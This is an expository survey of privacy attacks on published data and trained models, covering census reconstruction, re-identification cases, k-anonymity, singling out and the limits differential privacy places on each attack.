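In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2023), Dick, Dwork and colleagues dealt with multiple solutions differently, by running a randomized reconstruction many times and ranking each candidate record by how often it appeared. A record that appears in nearly every solution is probably real, even if the solutions disagree about much else. Their top-ranked records were correct much more often than baseline records drawn from the population distribution the data came from. An attacker with such a ranking can act on the most reliable records and ignore the rest, so low average accuracy gives little protection to the people whose records rank highest.

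### Plans for the 2030 census

The Bureau protected the 2020 census with differentially private noise, which reduced this attack's success on the exposed group to roughly that of guessing in proportion. Under current policy it will not do so in 2030, because the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order effective from 4 June 2026, bans adding noise to any of its statistical products. Agencies must prefer coarsening, such as rounding or merging categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

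According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (August 2026), the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, which rules out the 2010 method as well as the 2020 one. Swapping was a weak defence. When Abowd and colleagues swapped half of all housing units, 78% of the attack's matches in the exposed group were still correct. The Data Foundation's *Accuracy Access and Confidentiality Census Leadership Addresses the Disclosure Avoidance Order* adds that rounding up or down at random remains possible for some products but not for the 2030 census.

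The Bureau has not yet chosen a replacement. It plans to release a demonstration product in mid-2027 and to use public comments in decisions that the Data Foundation expects in 2028. Johnson and Bowen's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* describes the order as a move back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau itself has called insufficient.

Coarsening can stop reconstruction if it removes enough detail. Rounding alone may not, because rounding every count to the nearest multiple of five changes it by at most 2, the same error that failed to protect 10,000 people in the example above. Publishing far fewer counts does protect people, but the Bureau acknowledges that small areas and small population groups may lose the most detail. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports that the administration has also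 proposed removing the questions on race and ethnicity. This would remove the two characteristics that the 2010 attack inferred, but the method would still work on any characteristic the tables contain.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Much of the census dispute was about what to count as a successful reconstruction. Under the strictest rule, an exact match, 46.6% of the rebuilt census records were correct. Accepting the right age group instead of the exact age raised this to 91.9% for the same attack. Such a tolerance is reasonable if the less precise answer does the same harm, and age groups were precise enough to link most people to their records.

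Neither score means much without a baseline. In Dinur and Nissim's privacy definition each entry is a fair coin toss, so guessing gets about half of them right and 95% is impressive. Real characteristics are often much easier to guess. Francis and Wagner give the example of the sex of construction workers. If 98% of them are men, an attack that always answers "male" is right 98% of the time, which looks alarming against a baseline of 50% but harmless against one that takes occupation into account.

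Francis and Wagner also object that most measures use accuracy over all targets and leave out recall, here the share of targets for whom the attacker makes a prediction. A well-known attack on film ratings published by Netflix matched only 2 of 50 targets with very high confidence. An average over all 50 could make the data look safe even though those two people were at risk. They therefore rank predictions by confidence, compute precision at several levels of recall for the attack and the baseline, and combine the results into one score. On moderately anonymized data, this measure rated over a quarter of attacks as risky that the earlier approach had rated safe. The new measure also uses their stricter baseline, so recall alone does not account for the difference.

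### Synthetic data

A synthetic dataset contains artificial records generated by a model fitted to the real ones. It gives the attacker no exact counts to work back from, so the attacker learns patterns from the artificial records instead. Suppose the hospital publishes a synthetic table, and a neighbour knows Elif's age, sex and district. The neighbour trains a classifier on the synthetic rows to predict HIV status from those three columns, then applies it to Elif. Medical researchers use the same calculation to fill in missing values.

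Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) compared fourteen such attacks on thirteen ways of protecting a table, using five datasets. They had won the 2025 round of NIST's Collaborative Research Cycle, in which researchers attack protected data. Some attacks predict each hidden column separately, often with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Others use the links between hidden columns, so that a guess about income can inform a guess about housing. The most successful attack, CoBP-RA, starts with the random forests' probabilities for each column and adjusts them to fit one another.

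Their score gives more credit for rare values. If a value v occurs in count(v) of the n training records, a correct guess of v earns n/count(v) points, and the score is the share of available points that the attacker earns. If 100 of 1,000 patients have HIV, each correct "yes" earns 10 points and each correct "no" about 1.1, so each group is worth 1,000 points in total. Guessing "no" for everyone is right 90% of the time but scores only 50%. In general, always guessing the most common of C values scores 100/C percent, whatever the distribution.

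The choice of protection method affected the score far more than the choice of attack. The most exposed tables came from cell suppression and rank swapping, two older techniques that publish altered real records. Rank swapping exchanges similar values between records but leaves most columns untouched, so copying the published table row by row scored 49.3%. Among the true synthesizers, only TabDDPM came close, a diffusion model that learns to turn random noise into realistic records. It memorized individual people and mainly exposed those with unusual characteristics, whereas cell suppression mostly exposed the majority.

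Six of the methods offer differential privacy, and the researchers varied ε from 0.1 to 1,000. Reconstruction became steadily easier up to an ε of about 10. Beyond that, raising ε a hundredfold changed the score by about one point for most methods and never by more than 3.5. The formal guarantee is practically empty at such high values of ε, so the attacker is limited by how crudely these generators model the data. A generator that captured more detail could leak much more at the same ε.

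A high score can come from general patterns in the population, so, as with the census figures, it does not show that a release exposed anyone's own record. Golob and colleagues therefore ran each attack on people in the training data and on held-out people from the same population. Most of the success carried over to the held-out people and so came from general patterns. But two releases with the same success on held-out people could differ eightfold in how much they had memorized. Reconstruction and membership attacks ranked the protection methods almost identically, but they gave conflicting results for about a third of individual records, so a data holder who runs only one will overlook some of the people at risk.

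### Trained models

A trained model's parameters depend on its training data, and for simple models an attacker can use them to reconstruct training data exactly. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) gave the first such result for an informed attacker, who knows the model's parameters, the training method and every training record except one.

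Suppose a hospital fits a straight line by least squares to predict days in hospital from the number of earlier visits. It publishes the line days = 1 + visits. The attacker knows the records of three of the four patients.

| Patient | Visits | Days | Predicted days | Error | Error × visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Carla | 3 | 5 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
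| Total | | | | −1 | −4 |

Least squares makes both error columns add up to zero over the whole dataset. The missing patient must therefore contribute +1 to the first and +4 to the second. Dividing the second by the first gives four visits. The line predicts five days for four visits, so an error of +1 means the patient stayed four days. Balle and colleagues showed that the same reasoning works for a wider family of models, including logistic regression.

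Neural networks have no such formula, so the researchers trained a network to carry out the attack. They first trained many shadow models, each on the known records plus a different extra record, and then trained the attack network to produce the extra record from a shadow model's parameters. When applied to the real model, this network produced recognizable copies of missing images from standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs. A reconstruction only has to be close to the missing image to count as a success, and a blurred average "7" is fairly close to any 7, so the researchers compared each reconstruction with the most similar image the attacker already had. Training the model with differential privacy defeated the attack and reduced accuracy modestly.

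Later attacks needed less knowledge. Haim and colleagues recovered training images in 2022 from the parameters of small classifiers alone, using the fact that long training pushes the parameters towards a weighted combination of certain training examples. Attacks on generative models do not need the parameters. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues sampled text from the language model GPT-2, picked out 1,800 passages that looked suspicious and confirmed that 604 were memorized training text. Because the attacker cannot choose whose data comes out, the result shows that a model leaks training data but does not measure the risk to any particular person.

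Domingo-Ferrer doubts that reconstruction from models is practical. He argues that if a record contains 64 or more bits of information, finding it by testing every possibility is as hard as guessing a cryptographic key of that length. This is true, but none of these attacks uses exhaustive search. In the hospital example, two equations give the missing patient's record, and the work would be the same if the numbers had a hundred digits.

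Domingo-Ferrer also weighs two studies that reach different conclusions about whether ordinary measures against overfitting (learning the training data too closely) are enough. In one, researchers planted random sequences called canaries in a language model's training data and found that only differentially private training removed the leak completely. In the other, researchers ran a standard membership attack on ordinary records and found that the usual measures gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy. He suspects that canaries exaggerate the risk, because random sequences are extreme outliers. This is a fair criticism of canaries as a measure of the typical person's risk, but they may better approximate the risk to the most unusual people in a dataset.

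## Re-identification, singling out and attribute inference

The census researchers reconstructed records before linking them to names. When an organisation publishes individual records with only the names removed, an attacker can link them to names directly.

### From birth dates to names

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees in Massachusetts, held nearly a hundred details of each medical visit by about 135,000 employees and family members. It believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Latanya Sweeney paid 20 dollars for the voter list of the city of Cambridge, which gave names and addresses along with postcode, birth date and sex. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes her search for William Weld, then the state's governor. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them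 were men, and only Weld lived in his five-digit postcode. Anyone with both files could match these details and look up his diagnoses and prescriptions.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, had five postcodes, so two sexes and 100 years of birth dates gave 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans were likely to be unique on postcode, sex and date of birth. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. His own method is easy to check, so 63% is the safer figure to cite.

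Golle started from the number of people, n, who share a postcode, sex and year of birth. If births are spread evenly over the year, the expected number who have a birthday to themselves is

$$n\left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{n-1}.$$

For Americans under 50, the median group has about 200 people, of whom 116, or 58%, would share their birthday with no one else in the group. If a release gives only the month and year of birth, 4.2% of the population is unique, and if it gives only the year, 0.2% is.

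### Unique in the data, unique in the population, named

Elif is the only 67-year-old woman from the North in the hospital's table, so she is unique in the data. Her district may have hundreds of women her age, so she may not be unique in the population. A neighbour who already knows that she was a patient can still find her row, but a stranger who starts from the row and searches the electoral roll could find hundreds of candidates. If only five women in the district matched the row, a stranger who picked one at random would have a one-in-five chance of being right.

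A hospital can easily check which records are unique in its data, but it usually can't check which are unique in the whole population because it has no list of that population. Giving researchers a random sample of the patients who qualify for a study, as *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability* recommends, can make attackers less sure that their target is in the data.

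Naming a record also requires a list of named people that includes the person and has the same details. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports a test on volunteers who had put their DNA data online in the Personal Genome Project. Of 1,130 profiles, about 579 gave a postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to put names to 241 of these, or 42%, well below Golle's 63%. Some of the names were wrong. *How unique am I?*, from Sweeney's Data Privacy Lab, puts the accuracy at 84%, or 97% if nicknames and variants of first names count as correct.

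### The Netflix ratings

In 2006 the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each subscriber's record listed films, ratings from one to five and dates. Netflix told contestants that even subscribers who knew all their ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, because the company had released only a sample of its data and altered some of it.

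Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested re-identification by an attacker who knows a little about one Netflix subscriber's viewing, perhaps from a chat at work. Their algorithm scores every record by how closely its ratings and dates match what the attacker knows, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It declares a match only if the best score beats the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. The algorithm identified 99% of records from eight ratings, even when two of them could be completely wrong and the dates could be off by two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of records.

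Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the best match might have been a stranger who resembled the target. To check, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the algorithm again. In most cases it correctly found no match. Film-viewing records differ so much that a record's uniqueness in a large sample is good evidence that it is unique among all subscribers.

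They then looked for names on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. The site's terms limited their sample to a few dozen users. For two of these users, the best-matching Netflix record scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up. For nearly all the others, the margin was at most 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but margins that large are hard to attribute to chance. One of the matched records contained ratings of political, religious and gay-themed films that the user had not rated on IMDb.

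An agency could have guessed which columns an outsider would know in Weld's case, but it can't do the same for film ratings, because a colleague may remember any film a person has rated.

### What k-anonymity blocks

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity, which requires each record to share its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 others. To meet this requirement, the data holder replaces values with broader ones, such as an age range, or deletes them. A 2-anonymous version of the hospital's table could look like this, with a star for a deleted value.

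| Age | Sex | District | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | * | North | No |
| 34 | * | North | Yes |
| 51 | * | South | No |
| 51 | * | South | No |
| 67 | * | * | Yes |
| 67 | * | * | No |

A neighbour who looks for Elif now finds two rows and cannot tell which is hers. Carla gains no protection, because her row and David's already looked alike in the original table and both still contain "No". If both rows had contained "Yes", the table would have revealed the diagnosis of everyone in the group.

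Elif's own protection is weaker than it looks. Suppose the neighbour thought beforehand that she and Frank each had a 10% chance of having HIV, independently of each other. Seeing one "Yes" and one "No" for the two of them raises the neighbour's estimate for Elif to 50%, a ninefold increase in her odds. The rule limits how many rows an attacker must choose between, but not how much the attacker's belief about a person can change.

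Researchers later added conditions on the confidential column. ℓ-diversity requires a variety of values in each group, and t-closeness requires the mix of values in each group to be similar to the mix in the whole table.

### Two safe releases that expose a person

Sweeney warned that an attacker can join two k-anonymous versions of the same table if they share a column such as the diagnosis. She advised data holders to base each new version on the previous one, or to treat every column already released as a quasi-identifier. Both precautions work only if the data holder knows about the other release.

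*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an example of two hospitals in the same city that may not know about each other's releases. One publishes a 4-anonymous table and the other a 6-anonymous one. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, where she lives and that she visited both hospitals. The records that match her in the first table list AIDS, heart disease and two viral infections. Those in the second list AIDS, flu, two cases of tuberculosis and two of cancer. Only AIDS appears in both sets of records, so the employer learns that she has it.

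To measure how often this happens, Ganta and colleagues drew pairs of samples from two census datasets, with 5,000 people in both samples of each pair. They made each sample 5-anonymous separately and treated occupation as the secret. The attacker knew who was in both samples and could find each person's group.

| Dataset | Possible occupations | Exact occupation revealed | Narrowed to four or fewer |
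|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | about 12% | more than 60% |
| IPUMS | 247 | about 60% | about 95% |

With only 14 occupations, a large group may contain nearly all of them, so comparing two such groups rules out few. Larger values of k also weakened the attack. The extra conditions helped somewhat but made the groups much larger. On the IPUMS data with k = 10, the average person's group grew from 45 people to about 450 under ℓ-diversity and to nearly 1,300 under one setting of t-closeness.

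### Singling out

The GDPR's recitals list singling out among the means of identifying a person. A 2014 opinion by data protection authorities, quoted in *Design and evaluation of a data anonymization pipeline to promote Open Science*, describes it as isolating records that identify someone in a dataset. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) gives a mathematical definition. A dataset holds n records drawn independently from a population. The attacker sees the release and writes a description, which can be any yes/no test that applies to a record. The description isolates someone if exactly one record in the original dataset fits it, even if the attacker doesn't know the person's name.

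An attacker can also isolate people by luck. Let w, the weight of the description, be the probability that a random member of the population fits it. The chance that one particular record fits and the other n − 1 do not is w(1 − w)^(n−1). Any of the n records could be the one that fits, so the chance of isolating someone without seeing the release is

$$n \cdot w \cdot (1-w)^{n-1}.$$

This is largest when w = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), or about 37% for any large n. For a dataset of 365 people, and supposing that one person in ten is left-handed, some examples are:

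| Description | Weight | Chance of isolating someone |
|---|---|---|
| Born in March | 31 in 365 | practically zero |
| Born on 15 March | 1 in 365 | 37% |
| Born on 15 March and left-handed | 1 in 3,650 | 9% |
| Born on 15 March, with further details that fit one person in 1,000 | 1 in 365,000 | 0.1% |

An attacker can isolate someone 37% of the time with a birthday even if the mechanism releases nothing, so no mechanism can prevent this. Cohen and Nissim also give the example of a vegan, Dutch-speaking concert pianist born on 15 March. Isolating someone with a description like that even 10% of the time would be almost impossible without the release, although 10% is less than 37%. Such a description probably fits nobody else in the whole population either, so it can lead to a name. If every attack were compared with a flat 37%, a mechanism that published somebody's complete record 20% of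 the time would wrongly count as safe.

Cohen and Nissim call a mechanism secure if its release gives attackers only a negligible chance of isolating a record with a description of negligible weight. A quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the dataset grows, so this definition doesn't bound the risk for a particular table. They also give a version with explicit numbers, which limits the attacker's chance of success to at most e^ε times the baseline plus δ. Their attacker knows the population but none of the records, whereas Kulynych and colleagues assume an informed attacker.

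Differential privacy meets this definition, but so does a single exact count. A count of 365 people has 366 possible values, so an attacker without the release could guess it correctly with probability 1/366. Publishing the count can therefore multiply the best attacker's chance of success by at most 366, so a chance of one in several million remains small.

Many counts released together are not secure against singling out. Suppose the hospital publishes that one of its 365 patients was born on 15 March, and then how many patients born that day are left-handed, how many smoke, and so on. Each answer is 0 or 1 and describes the same person. After 20 such questions about characteristics that half the population has, the description fits one person in 383 million. Security against singling out is therefore not preserved under repeated releases, which Cohen and Nissim regard as a reason not to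 rely on it alone.

### Singling out from k-anonymous tables

The 2014 opinion concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that differential privacy "may not". Cohen and Nissim reached the opposite result. Suppose a 5-anonymous table has five identical rows for vegan, Dutch-speaking musicians born in the early 1970s in one postal area. The attacker adds a condition that one person in five meets, such as being born in the first 73 days of the year. The chance that exactly one of the five meets it is

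$$5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{5} \cdot \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{4} \approx 41\%.$$

The combined description is even rarer than the group's, so its baseline is practically zero. For larger k the success rate falls towards 37%.

The attack depends on rare group descriptions. "Aged 34, from the North" in the six-row table is not rare, so the attack achieves nothing there. Tables with dozens of columns are more vulnerable, because anonymizing software is designed to keep as much detail as k allows. Even then, an attacker who writes many such descriptions doesn't know which 37% of them succeeded.

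Lawyers may also object that, as the review *Anonymization* points out, the law treats anonymity as a property of the data, and often of their context, while definitions like this one apply to the mechanism. Cohen and Nissim show that k-anonymity cannot make every dataset anonymous, but this does not settle whether a particular k-anonymous table is personal data.

Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, addressed the attacker's uncertainty about which descriptions single out one person. His attack relies on good software deleting no more than it must. In the six-row table, the software would have kept the sex of the two 34-year-olds if it were the same for both, so one must be a man and the other a woman. The two 67-year-olds must likewise be a man and a woman, one from each district. The attacker has recovered part of what the hospital deleted, using only the table and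 the rule that produced it.

Cohen proved that, for some populations, this reasoning recovers a large share of the deleted values with near certainty from the output of any software that deletes the minimum according to a fixed hierarchy of categories. This holds even if the data holder treats every column as a quasi-identifier. The reasoning also yields many descriptions that each isolate a different person. But Cohen constructed the populations and hierarchies to suit the proof. As far as he knew, none of the free anonymization packages he listed guarantees that it deletes the minimum, and he did not try the attack on them.

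Cohen's practical attack needed no special population. Harvard and MIT had published the records of 476,532 students on edX, their online course platform. They had made the data 5-anonymous separately for 17 overlapping sets of columns, such as a student's sex, birth year, country and number of forum posts in one course. But 33,925 students were unique on all these columns together, and 9,125 were still unique when Cohen allowed for missing entries. The release also broke its own 5-anonymity rule, because the team deleted some rows after making the combinations of courses 5-anonymous, which left 245 students with a combination that nobody else had.

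Cohen then searched LinkedIn for 135 students whose course certificates, alone or with one other detail, made them unique. He found three and estimated a 90% to 95% chance that each match was correct. The ethics board did not let him contact the students to check. All three had dropped a course, which their LinkedIn profiles did not show.

### Scoring guesses about a known person

Attribute inference means guessing an unknown characteristic of a known person. An attacker can do this by finding the person's row, as with the edX students, or without finding it, as with Carla.

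The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* favors reporting precision together with coverage, meaning recall or a similar measure of how many targets the attacker makes predictions for. Cohen's search had an estimated precision of at least 90% and a coverage of 2%, so scoring it over all 135 students would have made it look almost harmless.

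The same paper gives an example of how a perfect score can be meaningless. If an election ends with 500 votes for one candidate and 600 for another, anyone can "reconstruct" every ballot by writing down 500 As and 600 Bs. The list is exactly right but doesn't reveal how any individual voted. An attacker guessing a particular person's vote can do no better than name the winner, which is right about 55% of the time.

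An attack's precision can be compared with a baseline's only if both make predictions for the same share of targets. Francis and Wagner's 2025 measure, which ranks predictions by confidence, accounts for this.

| Targets predicted, most confident first | Attack precision | Baseline precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 70% |
| 100 | 75% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 65% |

Over all 1,000 people, the attack does worse than the baseline, but it does far better on its ten most confident predictions. The data holder can also choose the targets in advance, for example the people with the highest salaries if it suspects that its synthetic data protect them poorly. Some attacks produce no ranking and have to make a prediction for everyone.

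As in the census dispute, a high hit rate may reflect only a pattern in the population. If an attacker guesses the most common race and ethnicity, but only in blocks where everyone has the same race and ethnicity, precision is 100% and coverage is 11% of the population. If we remove one person from such a block with 40 residents, the other 39 still lead to the same guess, so the baseline is also 100% and that person's own answer added nothing. In a block with a single resident, the guess is right only because the table publishes that resident's answer, and without it the attacker would have no answers from the block to learn from. Precision is the same in both blocks, so an agency has to calculate the baseline for each block to find the residents it has exposed.

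## How a differential privacy guarantee limits each attack

Differential privacy limits how well anyone can tell whether a release came from a dataset or from a neighbouring one, which differs in one person's record. Guessing a patient's occupation or reconstructing their whole record is a different task, so a hospital that knows its ε still has to work out how often such attacks can succeed. It can do this by converting one kind of attack into another, or by bounding the success rate of each attack directly.

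### Games and reductions

*SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin et al., 2023) describes each attack as a game between an attacker and a referee, like the membership game. The games differ in what the attacker must guess, what the attacker knows and who picks the target. A game measures the risk to an average person if the target is drawn at random, and the risk to the most exposed person if the attacker picks the target. In the game that corresponds to differential privacy, the attacker picks two neighbouring datasets, the referee runs the mechanism on one of them, and the attacker guesses which one.

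Salem and colleagues score an attacker by success minus baseline, divided by one minus the baseline. For a coin toss this is twice the additive advantage. With (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the score in the game with two neighbouring datasets is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1},$$

which is 0.46 for ε = 1 and δ = 0, or 73% right answers.

A reduction converts any attacker in one game into an attacker in another game who achieves at least c times the original score. So if no attacker can score above p in the second game, none can score above p/c in the first.

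| An attack that achieves | yields an attack on | with a score of at least |
|---|---|---|
| attribute inference, score A | membership | A |
| membership inference, score A | an attribute with m values | A/m |
| membership inference, score A | a whole record with N possible values | A/N |
| membership inference, score A | two neighbouring datasets | A |
| reconstruction, success γ of at least ½ | two neighbouring datasets | 2α(γ − ½) |

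The recipe in the top row turns an attribute attack into a membership test. Suppose an attacker guesses HIV status correctly for 80% of the people in the data and 60% of those outside it. To test whether Elif is in the data, someone who knows her full record runs this attack on her other characteristics and declares her a member if the guess matches her real status. This test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 60%. The difference, 0.2, is also the attribute attack's score, which Salem and colleagues define as its success rate on members minus its success rate on outsiders.

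An attacker can use a membership test to infer an unknown attribute, but the guaranteed score is divided by m, the number of possible values. The attacker picks one value at random, completes the record with it, runs the membership test on that record, and names the value if the test is positive. The score falls because only one of the m values is right. If the hospital's records allow 100 ages, two sexes, two districts and two HIV statuses, there are 800 possible records, so a membership score of 0.2 guarantees a reconstruction score of only 0.00025. An attacker who tests every value instead of a random one will usually do better than this.

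In the last row, the attacker draws two candidate records and the referee puts one of them in the data. The attacker then runs the reconstruction and names the candidate closer to the result. This answer is correct whenever the reconstruction lands within its permitted error and the candidates are more than twice that error apart. Both conditions hold with probability at least α. The method fails for a reconstruction that succeeds less than half the time, even though an attack that rebuilt one patient record in ten would be a serious breach for a hospital.

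A release can resist membership inference and still allow reconstruction. Suppose a dataset holds the answers of 10,000 people, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and the exact number of yeses is published. Salem and colleagues prove that a membership attacker who knows only the population distribution scores at most 1/√n, here 0.01. But an attacker who knows 9,999 of the answers can subtract their yeses from the published count and recover the last answer exactly.

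A reconstruction attack can succeed where the usual membership attack fails, even though rebuilding a record seems harder than recognizing it, because the two attackers know different things. If the membership attacker also knows all the other records, successful reconstruction does imply successful membership inference. A hospital that tests its exact statistics only with the usual membership attack may therefore pass the test and still be exposed to someone who knows most of its patients' records.

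Differential privacy also does not stop anyone from inferring properties of the population behind the data. A noisy count from a large hospital shows fairly precisely what share of its patients smoke. Salem and colleagues cite a differentially private program for classifying network traffic whose output still showed whether the training data included visits to Google. This is not a failure of differential privacy, which compares the output with and without one record.

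### Reconstruction robustness

The reduction from reconstruction gives a weak limit when the record is hard to guess. With ε = 1 it caps success at about 73%, even if the attacker's chance without the release was one in a million. Balle and colleagues therefore limit reconstruction directly. Let z be the target's record, which the attacker believes to be drawn from some prior, and ẑ the attacker's reconstruction. An error function ℓ measures how far apart they are. A mechanism is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust for that prior if, whatever the other records and whatever the attack,

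$$P[\ell(z, \hat z) \le \eta] \le \gamma.$$

Choosing ℓ and η is a policy decision about what counts as harm. If a reconstructed photograph of a car shows a legible number plate, a blurred background may not matter.

The baseline κ is the success rate of the best single guess made without the release:

$$\kappa = \max_{\hat z} P[\ell(z, \hat z) \le \eta].$$

Balle and colleagues prove that under pure differential privacy an attacker's chance γ of reconstructing a record is at most κe^ε, where κ is the chance of doing so without seeing the output. When ε = 1, a chance of one in a million can grow to at most 2.7 in a million, far below the 73% bound from the reduction.

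The formula also shows why models trained with a large ε can resist reconstruction. Suppose a record is a list of 100 numbers and, before seeing the model, the attacker knows only that it lies in a ball of radius 1, with every position equally likely. A guess then lands within ½ of the record with probability 2^(−100), about 8 in 10^31. With ε = 50, which offers no practical protection against membership inference, the chance after seeing the model is still below five in a billion.

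Protection against reconstruction depends on how little the attacker already knows about the record. If the attacker has narrowed it down to two equally likely candidates, the baseline is 50% and ε = 50 guarantees nothing useful. Balle and colleagues show that limiting attackers who have only two candidates is enough to imply differential privacy. For ε = 1, suppose the attacker gives one candidate a probability of 73% and the other 27%, so that naming the likelier one is right 73% of the time. If no attacker can beat 73% after seeing the mechanism's output, for any pair of records and whichever of the two is likelier, the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1.

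### One limit for three attacks

Kulynych and colleagues replace ε with the trade-off function f, the lowest false negative rate any membership test can reach at each false positive rate. Their limit covers singling out, attribute inference and reconstruction by an attacker who knows every other record:

$$\text{success} \le 1 - f(\text{baseline}).$$

The proof treats each attack as a membership test in disguise.

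1. Fix one possible record z for Elif. Let s(z) be the attack's chance of success when z is in the data, and b(z) the chance that the same attack would hit z using a release made without her record.
2. "The attack hits z" is a test for whether z is in the data, with a true positive rate of s(z) and a false positive rate of b(z). So s(z) ≤ 1 − f(b(z)).
3. Average over the attacker's prior for z. The function 1 − f is concave, meaning that its curve bends downwards, so the average of 1 − f(b(z)) is at most 1 − f applied to the average of b(z).
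4. A release made without Elif's record is unrelated to z, so an attack on it is a blind guess. The average of b(z) is therefore at most the baseline, and 1 − f never falls as its argument grows.

In the version for singling out, the attacker has to write a description that fits Elif and none of the known records. The baseline is the description's weight w, the probability that it fits a person drawn from the attacker's prior. Cohen and Nissim's explicit limit for an attacker who knows only the population is n(e^ε w + δ), where n is the number of people in the data. With 1,000 people, a weight of 1 in 5,000, ε = 1 and a negligible δ, their limit is 54%, while the limit for Elif alone is 0.05%. Part of the gap arises because Cohen and Nissim's attacker succeeds by isolating any of the 1,000 people, which happens by chance 16% of the time, though Kulynych and colleagues attribute the gap to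 looseness in the earlier proof.

Normal noise with μ = 1, such as noise with a standard deviation of 1 added to the hospital's HIV count, gives the following limits.

| Baseline | Highest success | Largest gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 |
| 10% | 38.9% | 28.9 |
| 31% | 69% | 38.3 |
| 50% | 84.1% | 34.1 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 8.9 |

The gain is at most 38.3 percentage points at any baseline, which is also the largest possible difference between the true and false positive rates of a membership test on the release. At a baseline of 1%, the formula that Balle and colleagues derived for this type of noise gives 12.6%, and the bound from the trade-off function is about a quarter lower.

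The limit can still be far above what any attacker can achieve. For a yes/no fact, Kulynych and colleagues prove a tighter limit, which is 69% instead of 84% at a baseline of 50%. If a tenth of patients have HIV, an attacker who says "no" for everyone is right 90% of the time, and with μ = 1 the best use of the release raises this to only 90.1%. As with Warner's spinner, such a small average gain can hide large changes in the odds for a few people.

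### The 2020 census and the amount of noise

The Census Bureau's state-level release from the 2020 census satisfies differential privacy with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10^(−10). Kulynych and colleagues compare three analyses of the same noise by the largest gain over any baseline that each allows an attack.

| Analysis | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| The single pair of ε and δ | more than 99 points |
| Rényi differential privacy, which limits averages of powers of the likelihood ratio | 73 points |
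| The trade-off function | 52 points |

The figure in the top row is close to no guarantee, and an official who saw only that might reasonably have rejected the release. The bottom figure is still high, but it applies to an attacker who holds every other census record and starts from the worst baseline.

Kulynych and colleagues add that the gain is under 0.001 of a point for an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000. This is limited reassurance, because answering "no" for everyone is right 99.99% of the time, and even a list of every patient's diagnosis would add only 0.01 of a point. The gain can be much larger if the attacker's baseline chance of success is one in 10,000, for example because the secret has 10,000 equally likely values. A normal-noise curve with the same largest gain of 52 points has a μ of about 1.4 and allows such an attacker to succeed about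 1% of the time, which is a gain of one point and a hundredfold increase.

A tighter calculation also lets a data holder add less noise for the same limit on attacks. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) proposed choosing the amount of noise according to how much attack success the data holder will tolerate, and applied this to membership inference. Kulynych and colleagues extend this approach to the other attacks and find that about 20% less noise is enough. They adapted the language model GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews are positive, using a training method that adds normally distributed noise at every step. When they allowed the attacker a gain of at most 15 points, accuracy rose from 52%, barely better than chance, under the Rényi analysis to 70% under the new one. On small photographs, with a permitted gain of 25 points, accuracy rose only from 65% to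 68%.

In a simulation of a query service, each answer had Laplace noise with ε = 0.2, and the attacker's baseline success rate was 10%. If the answers may raise that rate by at most 20 percentage points, the service can answer 15 questions under the new analysis and 5 under the standard one.

These limits apply to one privacy unit. A developer who trains a language model on web pages often has to define the unit as a single document, so the limits do not cover everything the model learns about a person who appears in many documents.

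### When the attacker knows something about the target

*Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer et al., 2026) argues that reconstruction robustness can mislead because its definition gives the attacker the release but no facts about the particular target. Real attackers usually have such facts. Sweeney, for example, had Governor Weld's birth date.

They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits they had trained with differential privacy. The attacker knew 999 of the 1,000 training images and had to pick the last one from eight equally likely candidates, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. The success rate stayed within the limit 1 − f(12.5%) when the attacker's only other information was the model, but exceeded it when the attacker was also told which digit the missing image showed.

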